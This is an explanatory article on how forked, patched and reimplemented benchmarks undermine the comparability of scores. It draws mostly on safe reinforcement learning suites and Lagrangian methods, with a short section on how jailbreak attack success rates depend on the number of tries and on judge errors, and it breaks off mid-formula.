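# Forked and patched benchmarks and the comparability of results in AI safety research

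## What is a forked or patched benchmark, and what must stay fixed for two scores to be comparable?

AI researchers compare methods by running them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with the code that runs them, the scoring rule and the test protocol. In AI safety research, a benchmark might measure how often a simulated robot enters a forbidden area, or how often a language model complies with requests for help with a crime. A claim of progress is usually based on a difference between two scores, which is informative only if both scores come from the same test. Researchers often change a benchmark before using it, even if only to make it run.

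Suppose a research group has a new method for training a simulated robot to reach targets without crossing hazard zones. The standard older method has a published score of 60 on a well-known benchmark. The benchmark's six-year-old code will not install on the group's machines, so a student downloads a copy that another laboratory has repaired. As part of the repair, that laboratory moved the benchmark to a newer physics simulator, in which the robot happens to brake a little faster. The new method scores 70 on this copy, and the group publishes 70 against 60 under the benchmark's usual name. Nobody has lied, but the older method might also have scored higher with faster brakes, and nobody has tested it on the repaired copy.

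### The terms

The repaired copy in this story is a fork, a copy of a benchmark's or method's code that someone then develops separately from the original. A patch is a change to existing code, such as a bug fix or an edit needed to make it run. Forks tend to start with a patch, but a researcher can also patch code without creating a fork, for example by editing three lines on a laptop and never publishing them.

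A baseline is an older or simpler method against which researchers compare a new one. If the original code is missing or broken, others may write a reimplementation, a new program that carries out the published method. Every method also has hyperparameters, settings that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model). The tuning budget is the number of settings a researcher tries for a method before reporting its best result. In tests of language models, the harness is the code around the model that builds prompts, runs tools, parses answers and decides when to stop.

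*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), from government AI institutes, uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, and notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. In its version numbering, a "patch" is a bug fix, not a design change. A wider sense that covers both is more useful here, because a bug fix can also change a score.

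### A score has five inputs

It helps to write a benchmark score as a function, S(a, i, h, E, m).

| Input | Meaning | In a robot-navigation test | In a test of a language model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | algorithm | the training method | the attack or defence under study |
| i | implementation | whose code, with which library versions | whose code, with which library versions |
| h | hyperparameters | learning rate, starting penalty weight | sampling temperature |
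| E | environment version | simulator release, size of the hazards | the list of requests, the harness |
| m | measurement protocol | cost limit, number of test episodes | who judges the answers, tries per request |

With primes for the new method's side, a claimed gain is

S(a′, i′, h′, E′, m′) − S(a, i, h, E, m).

The paper will attribute this difference to the algorithm a′. That is justified only if the other four inputs match, or if someone has shown that the mismatch does not matter. Otherwise, some or all of the difference may come from the other inputs.

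Matching means something slightly different for each input. E can be identical on both sides. Two algorithms need at least some different code, so the closest a researcher can get to matching implementations is to build both in one codebase and share everything except the part that defines the algorithm. Giving both methods the same hyperparameters may be unfair, because a learning rate that suits one can make the other perform badly. A researcher can instead give both the same tuning budget.

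NAAIMES divides the measurement protocol into generating outputs and scoring them. Scoring criteria and graders should always be the same. Prompts and settings may differ between models when the aim is to find the best each can do, since a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about that model's ability.

If the environments cannot be matched, a researcher can run the baseline on both versions and show that its score does not change. This is good evidence that the results are comparable, but the difference between versions could still affect the new method's score.

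Researchers also have to decide what the candidate is. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two language models that score 62 and 58 on a benchmark for agents, meaning models that act over many steps with tools. The gap supports a claim about the models if both ran in the same harness, but if each ran in a harness built for it, the gap is between two complete systems. Either comparison is legitimate if the researchers declare which one they are making. Any material difference outside the candidate and the declared set of varied conditions is an uncontrolled confound. Even a perfectly matched comparison is still conditional on E and m.

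### Splitting a gain

Suppose the group in the invented case now runs the older method on the fork, with the original code, settings and scoring, and it scores 66. They then tune it as carefully as they tuned their own method, and it scores 69.

| Run | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, published, original version | 60 | |
| Baseline, rerun on the fork | 66 | +6, environment |
| Baseline, tuned on the fork | 69 | +3, tuning |
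| New method, on the fork | 70 | +1, method |

Of the 10 points in the headline, 6 come from the environment, 3 from tuning and 1 from the method. (The example assumes that implementation and measurement contribute nothing.)

The split between environment and tuning depends on the order of the steps. If the group had first tuned the baseline on the original version and got 65, then moved it to the fork and got the same 69, tuning would account for 5 points and the environment for 4. Perhaps good settings mostly help the robot learn to slow down before a hazard, which faster brakes partly achieve anyway, so each change adds less once the other is in place. Averaging over the two orders gives 5 points for the environment and 4 for tuning. Game theorists call the general form of this average the Shapley value. It is a convenient convention, but it does not reveal a true share for each change.

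The method's contribution is one point in both orders because both change the algorithm last. That contribution could be different on the original version. If the new method scored 63 there, it would trail the tuned baseline by 2 points, and the ranking of the two methods would depend on the version used.

A gap of 1 point may also be chance. Training involves random numbers, so S should be an average over repeated runs. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and each method gets three runs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so a 1-point lead is not good evidence that one method is better. Repeated runs are rare where training is expensive. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and found 4 that stated more than one training run or gave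 a spread.

### Quoting a number and rerunning the code

The group in the story quoted the baseline's score of 60, meaning it copied the number from an earlier paper. The 66 came from rerunning the baseline. The two practices fail in different ways.

Quoting a published score takes little work, and the original authors presumably knew how to run their own method, but the score still depends on the E and m they used. Quoting is also common. In Türkoğlu's sample, 22 of the 40 reports took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and 8 reran the models they compared against under one setup. Language models did the coding and a script checked their quotations, but no human has yet checked the coding, so the exact counts may be somewhat off. The counts measure how often a mismatch was possible, not how often one distorted a result.

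A paper can also copy another paper's results without saying so. SMOTE balances a dataset by generating artificial examples of its rarer class, and many later methods use it as a baseline. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of that literature, describes a paper in which six columns of results match another group's table value for value on all nine datasets the two papers share. The later paper mentions using the same datasets but not copying the baseline results, so a reader would naturally assume the baselines were rerun under identical conditions.

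Rerunning a baseline restores control over E and m but may compromise i and h. Whoever reruns a baseline usually hopes to beat it, and may stop tuning once it produces a plausible number. A reimplementation can also contain mistakes, and sometimes the baseline must be modified before it will run in the new setting. The safe-learning paper *EigenSafe* (2025) reports that its baselines were not designed for quite the same problem, so it modified them "only minimally and only when necessary" and gave them all the same hyperparameter values. That choice is reasonable, but readers cannot tell from the report how far each baseline was from its best settings.

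Some evidence on how often papers understate baseline performance comes from machine learning on graphs (networks of nodes and links). *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) extracted 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1 percent of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a value another paper had already recorded for the same method. In 38.5 percent of the cases measured, using the better value closed at least half the gap between the method and the best known result on that dataset.

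The 67.1 percent figure probably overstates the problem. A paper with dozens of table entries has dozens of chances to contain a low one, and where neither paper gave a spread, Ritzert counted any difference as significant. Among individual results, the highest share on any dataset was 29.6 percent. Some of the gaps may also come from papers that used incompatible protocols under the same dataset name. That would excuse an individual low baseline, but it would still be a problem for anyone comparing scores across papers.

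A careful group would first rerun the baseline on the original version, if it can get that version to work. If the baseline scores close to the published 60, the code is probably sound, and any difference in its score on the fork is then due to the fork.

### Why the changes are hard to see

A fork usually keeps the benchmark's name or a similar one, so readers who compare scores by name may not notice the changes. Private edits are even harder to notice, because a researcher who has spent an afternoon getting old code to run is likely to consider the fix too minor to report. Such fixes are often necessary. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 39 percent of the language-model safety benchmarks it audited ran without modification, and warned that results reported on the same benchmark in different papers may come from different code.

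A 6-point shift in a score is harder to notice than a crash, and even the people who ran the experiment can miss it. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared AutoML systems, which are programs that choose and tune a machine-learning model automatically within a time limit. An audit of the study's own files found a later, partial rerun stored beside the original results, with nothing to mark which replaced which. Loading all the files together produced an apparent improvement from 70 to 91. This was an artefact of programs competing for the same machine, and the clue was that the median running time of the study's own system had risen from 97 to 146 seconds on the same datasets. The paper concludes that merged results are comparable only if every system in them was "re-measured together".

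A record of the exact code would expose many such differences. NAAIMES advises evaluators to log the commit hash, which identifies one exact version of a codebase, along with the model version and all protocol settings. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST opened for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

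### Safe reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence on altered benchmarks concerns safe reinforcement learning, or safe RL. In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Safe RL adds a separate measure of harm, the cost. Let R(π) be the expected total reward per episode and C(π) the expected total cost. The problem is then to

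maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit, the highest average cost per episode at which the agent still counts as safe.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this as the standard form and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. In their experiments, each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost limit d is 25. An agent can therefore count as safe while making unsafe contact in up to 2.5 percent of its steps on average. Safety Gym defines the costs but lets the user choose d, so two papers can both report results on it while using different limits for what counts as safe.

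A safe RL result needs both reward and cost. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it, whatever their rewards. In their tests, constrained policy optimisation earned 0.78 of an unconstrained agent's reward, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.24. But constrained policy optimisation also incurred 0.59 of the unconstrained agent's excess cost, against 0.03 for PPO-Lagrangian, so comparing rewards alone would put the wrong method first. Ray and colleagues tuned these baselines by hand, ran each with three random seeds, and cautioned that the results should not be taken as the best each type of algorithm could do.

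PPO-Lagrangian belongs to the family of Lagrangian methods, which turn the constrained problem into a single objective with an adjustable penalty:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the price of a unit of cost. Training alternates between two moves. It adjusts the policy to raise L, and it adjusts λ to lower L. Since L changes with λ at the rate −(C(π) − d), the second move is

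λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. With d = 25 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and the next policy update weighs safety more heavily. An average cost of 15 lowers λ by 0.1.

The update adds up past violations, so λ responds late. It keeps rising until cost has fallen to the limit, by which point it may be too high. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified this as integral control, which is prone to oscillation and overshoot. They added terms that react to the current violation and to its rate of change. Step size and starting value matter for a method like this, so any comparison that involves one should include its hyperparameters.

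The family also shows that the five inputs are not sharply separated. Setting the two added terms to zero gives the traditional method, so what one group presents as a new algorithm another could describe as a setting. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both the traditional and the improved update as special cases of a third. The label "Lagrangian" can also apply to different learning algorithms, and *SGPC* (2026) lists PPO-Lag, SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag among its results. That paper writes its penalty in terms of a learned estimate of cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) found such estimates too biased for setting λ in its environments and used the real cost of each training episode instead. Two programs can therefore share the update rule above but apply it to different measures of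 cost.

### Attack success rate and judges

The usual safety measure for language models is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge labels the model's output unsafe because it complies. The judge can be a rule, a classifier or a language model. Attackers often use a jailbreak, a rewording or other trick meant to get past the model's refusals.

The definition does not specify how many tries each request gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 0.89 and another 0.31. The first attack drew 392 responses per request and kept the most promising one. The second used a long search to find a good prompt, then drew a single response. An attack that works 1 percent of the time on a given request will succeed at least once in 392 independent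 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 percent. In the notation above, m differed between the two attacks, so the gap cannot be credited to a.

The judge can open a gap even when the number of tries is equal. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

tα + f(1 − α).

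Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 0.5 and a judge is right 80 percent of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge's true positive rate (t) is 0.76 and its false positive rate (f) is 0.16 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. Using the same judge, with equal overall accuracy on both models, therefore doesn't make their scores comparable if the balance of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

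The same researchers also measured a real gap that can be split like the 10 points in the invented example. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries per request, but gave its baseline of undisguised requests only one try each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best jailbreak scored 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the undisguised requests 50 tries as well, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and measured 0.83. Their judge was not identical to the original one, so the remaining gap of 0.05 is only approximate. Still, most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage disappears once the baseline gets the same number of tries.

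## How have the test environments of safe reinforcement learning drifted apart?

Safe reinforcement learning once had something close to a common benchmark. OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 partly because methods were hard to compare. Ray and colleagues complained that different papers used different environments and procedures. Other groups have since rebuilt or extended Safety Gym on other physics engines. They kept many of the task and robot names, and usually the cost limit of 25, but changed much about the tasks and robots themselves.

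On the easiest constrained version of a task called Point Goal, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a reward of 12.5 and a cost of 37.6 for PPO-Lagrangian, which exceeded the cost limit. On the task of the same name in a newer suite, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9 for PPO-Lagrangian. Comparing these results directly would suggest that reward had almost tripled and an unsafe agent had become safe, even though the algorithm was not new. Tomilin and colleagues warn against this comparison.

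### Four suites

Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, through a Python interface called mujoco-py. It has three robots. Point can turn and drive forwards or backwards, Car has two driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, and Doggo walks on four legs. The robot must reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. It may also have to avoid hazards (flat circles on the ground), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. It senses them through simulated lidar sensors, each of which registers one kind of object in every direction around the robot. The layout changes at the start of every episode.

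*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) was the first of the rebuilt suites. It used the free PyBullet engine because MuJoCo was proprietary at the time, and it collected tasks from several earlier papers into one codebase. Its robots are a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant", and 24 simulated laser rays detect obstacles where a task needs them. The robots run in circles, gather apples among bombs, reach goals or run down an avenue with a speed limit. By the time Gronauer's report appeared, DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced that it would release the source code, which removed the original reason for changing engines but left two suites in existence.

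Safety-Gymnasium, a direct successor to Safety Gym, followed in 2023. It revised Safety Gym's three robots and added several new ones. It also turned Circle, which Safety Gym had included only for debugging, into a full task. The other additions were camera-based tasks, multi-robot tasks and tasks with a speed limit. Many researchers had already been using speed-limit tasks without an official library.

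CRAX moved the simulation onto graphics processors so that thousands of copies of a task can run at once. It uses MJX, a version of MuJoCo written for that hardware. On three tasks found in both suites, Tomilin and colleagues measured peak speeds 25 to 180 times those of Safety-Gymnasium. They estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks on one processor, would have taken close to a year on the older suite. They also made the navigation tasks harder, since users can now run far more training.

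| | Safety Gym | Bullet-Safety-Gym | Safety-Gymnasium | CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Physics engine | MuJoCo via mujoco-py | PyBullet | MuJoCo directly; Isaac Gym for robot hands | MJX |
| Robots in navigation tasks | Point, Car, Doggo | Ball, Car, Drone, Ant | Point, Car, Doggo, Racecar, Ant | Point, Ant, Humanoid, Spider |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 250 to 1,000 | 1,000 in Goal | 200 to 2,000 |
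| Cost limit in the suite's own tests | 25 | 25, 10 or 0.2 | 25 | 25, with some runs at 15 and 35 |

Robots and tasks that share a name can also differ between suites. Point in Safety Gym has to turn before it can drive in a new direction, whereas Point in CRAX is a sphere that can immediately move in any direction, which presumably makes it easier to dodge a hazard. The car in Bullet-Safety-Gym has four wheels and takes a target speed and steering angle, so it is closer to Safety-Gymnasium's Racecar than to its Car. "Reach" means driving to a series of goals in Bullet-Safety-Gym and moving a two-jointed arm to a target in CRAX.

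The hazards have changed too. In Safety Gym, a step inside a hazard costs 1 wherever the robot stands. In CRAX, the cost of a round hazard in the Goal and Push tasks is a weight times

max(0, 1 − distance to the centre / radius),

so it is almost nothing at the edge and greatest in the middle. Suppose the weight is 1 and a robot crosses straight through the centre at constant speed. Its average cost per step inside is then 0.5, and a limit of 25 allows 50 such steps where Safety Gym would allow 25. Grazing the edges is cheaper still. CRAX pushes the other way in other respects, with more goals and denser hazards of mixed shape and size inside a walled arena. From the second level upwards it adds solid obstacles to Goal, and the target in Push starts to move. These changes don't cancel out in any predictable way, so no conversion factor would turn a CRAX score into a Safety-Gymnasium score.

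### What Safety-Gymnasium repaired

Safety-Gymnasium was created largely because Safety Gym had become hard to install. Safety Gym connects to MuJoCo through mujoco-py. According to Safety-Gymnasium's package page, the last commit to mujoco-py was in November 2021, and Safety Gym depends on a version from October 2019. That version also needs particular releases of the GCC compiler. Ji and colleagues show two error messages caused by another old dependency, a 2019 release of the numerical library NumPy. Anyone who wanted to use Safety Gym in 2023 therefore had to patch it, recreate an old software environment or switch to something else. Ji and colleagues removed mujoco-py and connected Safety-Gymnasium directly to MuJoCo.

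They also list several faults in the original, and these differ a good deal in how much they could have affected published results.

The clearest bug is in Safety Gym's "natural lidar", which traces rays through the simulated scene. Ji and colleagues found that it could miss low-lying objects. An agent that relied on it might run into an object it couldn't detect, and a researcher would blame the algorithm for the resulting cost. But Safety Gym defaults to "pseudo-lidar", which loops over the objects and fills in the readings directly. Ray and colleagues preferred it because it behaves better for some kinds of object. The bug should therefore have affected only users who changed the default.

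Safety Gym also declares that every observation can take any value from minus infinity to infinity, even where the sensor has a narrow range. Ji and colleagues say this causes no behavioural errors in the environment, and they reorganised the observations to make them easier to read. This repair is harmless for most users, but in principle it would affect a training program that uses the declared ranges to rescale its inputs.

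Ji and colleagues also object to costs of only 0 or 1. They argue that sending a vase flying should incur a higher cost than nudging it, and that an agent that breaks two rules at once should incur the cost of both. These arguments are sensible, but here Ji and colleagues disagree with a design choice, since Safety Gym works as its designers intended. Its environment builder can already report either the sum of all costs or a simple indicator, and the benchmark tasks use the indicator. If a robot stands in a hazard while touching a vase, at a cost of 1 each, the indicator records 1 for that step and the sum records 2. Under a limit of 25 per episode, the robot could spend 25 steps this way with the indicator but only 12 with the sum. Switching from the indicator to the sum therefore makes the safety requirement stricter even though the limit is still 25.

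Ji and colleagues adjusted the parameters of the Point and Car robots, which used to oscillate too much while running. This change seems the most likely to affect scores, though they mention it only in passing. A steadier robot is probably easier to steer past a hazard, and every navigation task with Point or Car now has different dynamics from the task of the same name in Safety Gym. The paper doesn't compare scores for the old and new robots, so the size of the effect is unknown and could be negligible. Researchers who compare a 2019 baseline with a new result on Safety-Gymnasium are assuming that the effect is negligible.

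### How a changed simulator changes a score

A physics engine calculates how hard two touching bodies push apart, how much they slip and how long they stay in contact. MJX and standard MuJoCo handle contact differently, and PyBullet is a separate engine. These differences can change both the reward and the cost reported in a safe RL result. Suppose each step of contact with a pillar adds 1 to the cost, and a bump lasts three steps in one engine and four in another. A robot that bumps into eight pillars per episode then has a cost of 24 in the first engine and 32 in the second. With a limit of 25, the same behaviour counts as safe only in the first engine.

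Training then adds to the difference. In the engine with longer contacts, a Lagrangian method keeps raising its penalty weight λ, so the agent learns to stay farther from pillars, takes longer routes and reaches fewer goals per episode. Both agents may end up with a cost near 25, and the difference between the engines then shows up only in reward. Equal costs are therefore weak evidence that two versions of a task are equally hard.

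Sensors work in a similar way. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists a value range of 0 to 1 and a maximum distance of 3 for the goal lidar. If a port cut the corresponding distance for hazards to 1.5, a fast robot would have half as long to react. It could either slow down and lose reward or keep its speed and enter more hazards. This matters particularly in the navigation tasks because, according to the documentation, all observations there are local, and the robot has no map to fall back on. A port that changes what the sensor detects therefore changes the task, whereas one that changes only the declared range of values may leave the task the same.

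The rule for ending an episode can change an agent's total cost even when its average cost per step stays the same. In CRAX, an episode with the ant ends early if the height of its torso leaves a set range, usually because the ant has fallen or flipped. An agent with an average cost of 0.05 per step accumulates a cost of 50 over 1,000 steps, twice the usual limit. If it falls after 400 steps on average, its cost is 20 and it counts as safe. Falling also reduces its reward, but a rule that ranks every safe agent above every unsafe one would still rank it above an agent that stays upright for all 1,000 steps with the same cost per step.

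The environments also differ in how they report the end of an episode, which has a less visible effect on learning. When a fall ends an episode, the agent can expect no further reward. When the time limit ends it at step 1,000, the robot could have carried on, and the training program should estimate the reward it would have received. Safety Gym returns a single flag, "done", for the end of an episode, while Safety-Gymnasium follows a newer convention with separate flags for the two cases. If a port mixes them up, the agent learns either that time limits are as bad as falls or that falls are as harmless as time limits. Either mistake changes the trained policy, even though the reward and cost functions are identical.

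### CRAX's test of its own fidelity

Tomilin and colleagues tried to measure how much their new engine had changed the behaviour of an inherited task. They had redesigned the navigation tasks, so they instead chose a task in which the ant earns reward for running forwards and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. Both suites use the same type of ant and the same limit of 2.62 metres per second, and the task has no hazards to place or sensors to match.

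They trained PPO-Lagrangian in each suite for 2 million steps, with 10 random seeds and a cost limit of 25. They first had to cut this task's episodes in CRAX from the usual 2,000 steps to 1,000 and turn off a rescaling of the reward. The test therefore shows how close CRAX can come to Safety-Gymnasium once their settings are aligned, which is closer than a user would get with the defaults.

In both suites, reward settled near 3,000 and cost oscillated around 25, but training in CRAX reached its plateau after about 1.0 million steps, compared with about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and overshot the cost limit by less. Reward also started near −10 in CRAX and near −175 in Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this gap to how the suites handle actions. In Safety-Gymnasium, an agent can request a very large force, which the simulator reduces before applying it, but the penalty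 is still based on the full request. CRAX limits the request beforehand, so an untrained agent receives a much smaller penalty.

Tomilin and colleagues present this only as a sanity check, and it is a useful one. The two suites do agree at the end of training, but the task makes agreement easy because reward comes from speed and the speed limit caps it. Ji and colleagues had tested eight constrained methods on the same ant task, and seven of them finished with rewards between 3,070 and 3,300. (Without any constraint, the agent earned about 5,900 at a cost of 944.) If nearly every competent method ends up near 3,000, two suites can both produce that reward and still differ in ways that would matter on a task that better separates good policies from mediocre ones.

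The difference in learning speed matters more than the matching endpoints, because safe RL papers often evaluate how quickly a method learns and how much harm it does during training. A group that ran its method on CRAX and quoted a Safety-Gymnasium baseline could report that its method needed about half as many steps and broke the limit less while learning. But PPO-Lagrangian shows the same apparent improvement when its own results on CRAX are compared with those on Safety-Gymnasium.

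This test also cannot establish how much of the difference comes from the engine, because each suite ran its own PPO-Lagrangian program, and the two programs differ in network size, optimiser settings and the treatment of actions. In the notation S(a, i, h, E, m), the algorithm a and most of the measurement protocol m matched, but i, h and E all varied. Running one program in both suites would have separated the effect of the engine from that of the code.

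### The cost limit is part of the task

Researchers can change the test without changing the environment's code by choosing a different cost limit d. Gronauer uses 25 for the Circle and Run tasks, 0.2 for Gather and 10 for most versions of Reach. These limits differ partly because an agent rarely hits a bomb in Gather but can spend many consecutive steps outside the safe zone in Circle.

The same cost limit can also impose different safety requirements when episode lengths differ. In Bullet-Safety-Gym's Circle task, the cost limit d is 25 for both the ball and the ant, but an episode lasts 250 steps for the ball and 1,000 for the ant. The ball may therefore incur an average cost of 0.1 per step, four times as much as the ant. CRAX applies a limit of 25 to episodes of 200 steps in its arm task and 2,000 steps in Push, so the allowance per step ranges from 0.125 down to 0.0125. A reported cost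 limit of 25 doesn't fully specify the safety requirement unless the paper also gives the episode length.

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted to each, but lowering the limit by 10 reduced reward substantially more than raising it by 10 increased it. If a baseline's published score comes from a limit of 25 and a new method's score from a limit of 15, the new method is at a disadvantage, and scaling the scores in proportion to the limits would not correct for it.

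The cost limit may determine whether a task tests safety at all. At the first level of CRAX's Humanoid Height task, a humanoid must run forwards under a low ceiling. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, finished with a cost of 20.2 and a reward of 5,230, the highest of any method. The policy counted as safe under the limit of 25, but would have failed under a limit of 15.

There are good reasons to set a limit of 0. Tomilin and colleagues point out that some applications, such as control of a nuclear reactor, leave no margin for error, and that some methods aim for strict guarantees and do not trade safety against reward. But Lagrangian methods are built around a positive limit. With d = 25, λ falls again once the average cost drops below 25, so the method can undo an excessive penalty. With d = 0, the usual update of λ reduces to λ ← λ + η C(π), where η is the step size as before. Cost is never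 negative, so λ can never fall, and it stops rising only when the cost is exactly zero.

Suppose d = 0, η is 0.01, and an untrained agent has an average cost of 50 during its first 100 updates. Those updates raise λ by 50. Even if the agent then makes only one unsafe contact every other episode, λ keeps rising by 0.005 per update. With d = 25, λ would instead fall by 0.245 per update for the same careful agent. As λ grows, the reward matters less relative to the cost, and the agent's best policy may be to stay away from anything interesting or not to move at all.

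Under a zero limit, a baseline may therefore earn very little reward, or it may keep a small residual cost and count as unsafe. A new method designed for strict safety could easily beat it. That result would support the claim that the new method is better when no violations are acceptable, but it would show little about how the two compare under the limits for which the baseline was designed. A simple adjustment, such as capping λ, might also remove some of the baseline's weakness. Cost can't even be reported in the usual way, because Ji and colleagues and Gronauer both divide it by the limit, which here is zero.

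### Changed scores and changed rankings

Scores therefore differ between versions. It is more important to know whether the ranking of methods also changes, because a paper that reruns every method on the same altered benchmark can still rank them correctly. The CRAX fidelity test included only one method, so it cannot show whether rankings change.

The difficulty levels within CRAX provide better evidence. Tomilin and colleagues changed only the task between levels and kept the programs, settings, engine and cost limit the same, so the levels are a controlled comparison of environment variants. In Point Goal, the first level has 12 hazards that the robot can pass through. The second has 8 hazards of that kind, 8 solid ones and smaller goals. The table shows the average reward of four safe RL methods over ten runs, with the cost in brackets.

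| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 (24.9) | 16.7 (7.3) |
| P3O | 33.6 (25.2) | 64.1 (23.4) |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 (25.1) | 73.3 (24.6) |
| CRPO | 33.2 (24.8) | 18.9 (26.1) |

On the first level the methods perform similarly, and PPO-Lagrangian officially wins because FOCOPS and P3O exceed the cost limit by 0.1 and 0.2. On the second level, PPO-Lagrangian earns less than a quarter of FOCOPS's reward and incurs less than a third of the allowed cost. Random variation between runs could explain the order on the first level, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large on the second. The second level adds solid obstacles and shrinks the goals, which is a much larger change than most ports make by accident, but the results still show that "the same task with different hazards" can produce a different winner.

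The table also shows that a strict limit can make a ranking fragile. If the scoring rule had tolerated a 1 percent overshoot, FOCOPS would have won the first level too, with the same policies, environments and training runs.

Rankings also depend on the mix of tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues found that second-order methods, which use the curvature of the objective to update a policy, did worse than others on the speed-limit tasks and better on navigation. Adding many speed-limit tasks to a suite, as Safety-Gymnasium did, can therefore lower these methods' average ranking even if the existing tasks stay the same. A variant may also be so hard that its results can't be used to rank methods. On the third level of CRAX's Spider Lift task, a six-legged robot has to walk on only two feet, and the methods that met the cost limit all earned rewards between 0.0 and 0.1.

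The results for constrained policy optimisation (CPO), one of the oldest methods in this field, are harder to interpret. CPO performed worse on safety than Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym, which contradicted the original CPO paper, which Achiam also co-wrote. Ray and colleagues inferred that the new environments were harder than the earlier ones, but they had also left out a component of the original method that predicted failures and adjusted the cost accordingly.

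In Bullet-Safety-Gym, CPO kept its average cost within the limit on 13 of 16 tasks, even without that component. Gronauer credits this to gradually reducing the random noise in the agent's actions to zero during training. He also tuned each method separately for every task and switched the noise off for the final test. The engine, tasks, code, settings and measurement therefore all differed from those in Safety Gym, and the results do not show which difference brought CPO within the limit. The ranking of methods changed less than the verdict on CPO's safety, since a Lagrangian method still beat CPO and two other constrained methods on 10 of the 16 tasks.

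These suites provide evidence that changing only the physics engine changes scores and learning curves, but no evidence about whether it changes the ranking of methods. Testing that would require running several methods from one codebase on a matched task in two engines. The ant task would be a convenient first test but not enough on its own, because the methods are so close together there that chance could reorder them.

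## Are two implementations of the same algorithm the same baseline?

Two research groups can use the same environment and name the same algorithm but run different programs. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured the effect of this for TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a common baseline that improves a policy in steps and limits how much each step can change the agent's behaviour. They ran TRPO with nominally the same hyperparameters in two public codebases, rllab and OpenAI Baselines, on two tasks that reward a simulated robot for moving forwards.

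| Average reward of TRPO | rllab | OpenAI Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 2,021 | 2,965 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 3,576 | 1,046 |

Neither codebase is simply better, so a researcher who wants to beat TRPO can pick an easier opponent without changing a single setting. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a later method meant to improve on TRPO, and in the same paper it averaged 2,715 on Hopper and 3,043 on HalfCheetah. Against the Baselines version of TRPO, PPO loses on Hopper and wins on HalfCheetah. Against the rllab version, it wins on Hopper and loses on HalfCheetah. (PPO's confidence interval on HalfCheetah runs from 1,920 to 4,165, so that last loss could be chance.)

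The settings did not match exactly. The rllab version predicted future reward with a linear function, while Baselines used a neural network. Henderson and colleagues also gave rllab batches of 20,000 steps instead of 5,000 in at least one of their codebase comparisons. The results above come from 500 rounds of training in each codebase, so if the larger batches applied there too, the rllab agents trained on four times as many steps.

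The paper also reports scores after 2 million steps, including scores for the original TRPO code. On Hopper, the original code scored 2,674, rllab 1,303 and Baselines 2,828. On HalfCheetah, the original code scored 1,939, rllab 834 and Baselines 205. The HalfCheetah gap between rllab and Baselines is small enough here to be chance, so the reversal between those two is less certain than it first looks. But the original code and Baselines scored about the same on Hopper and very differently on HalfCheetah.

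Each of these averages comes from only five runs. The same researchers also trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed clearly. Five runs per codebase can therefore establish a difference between codebases only if that difference is large.

### Where PPO's advantage came from

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked inside the code. TRPO and PPO both track the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. TRPO puts an explicit limit on the average distance between the two policies. PPO instead maximises the average of

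min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

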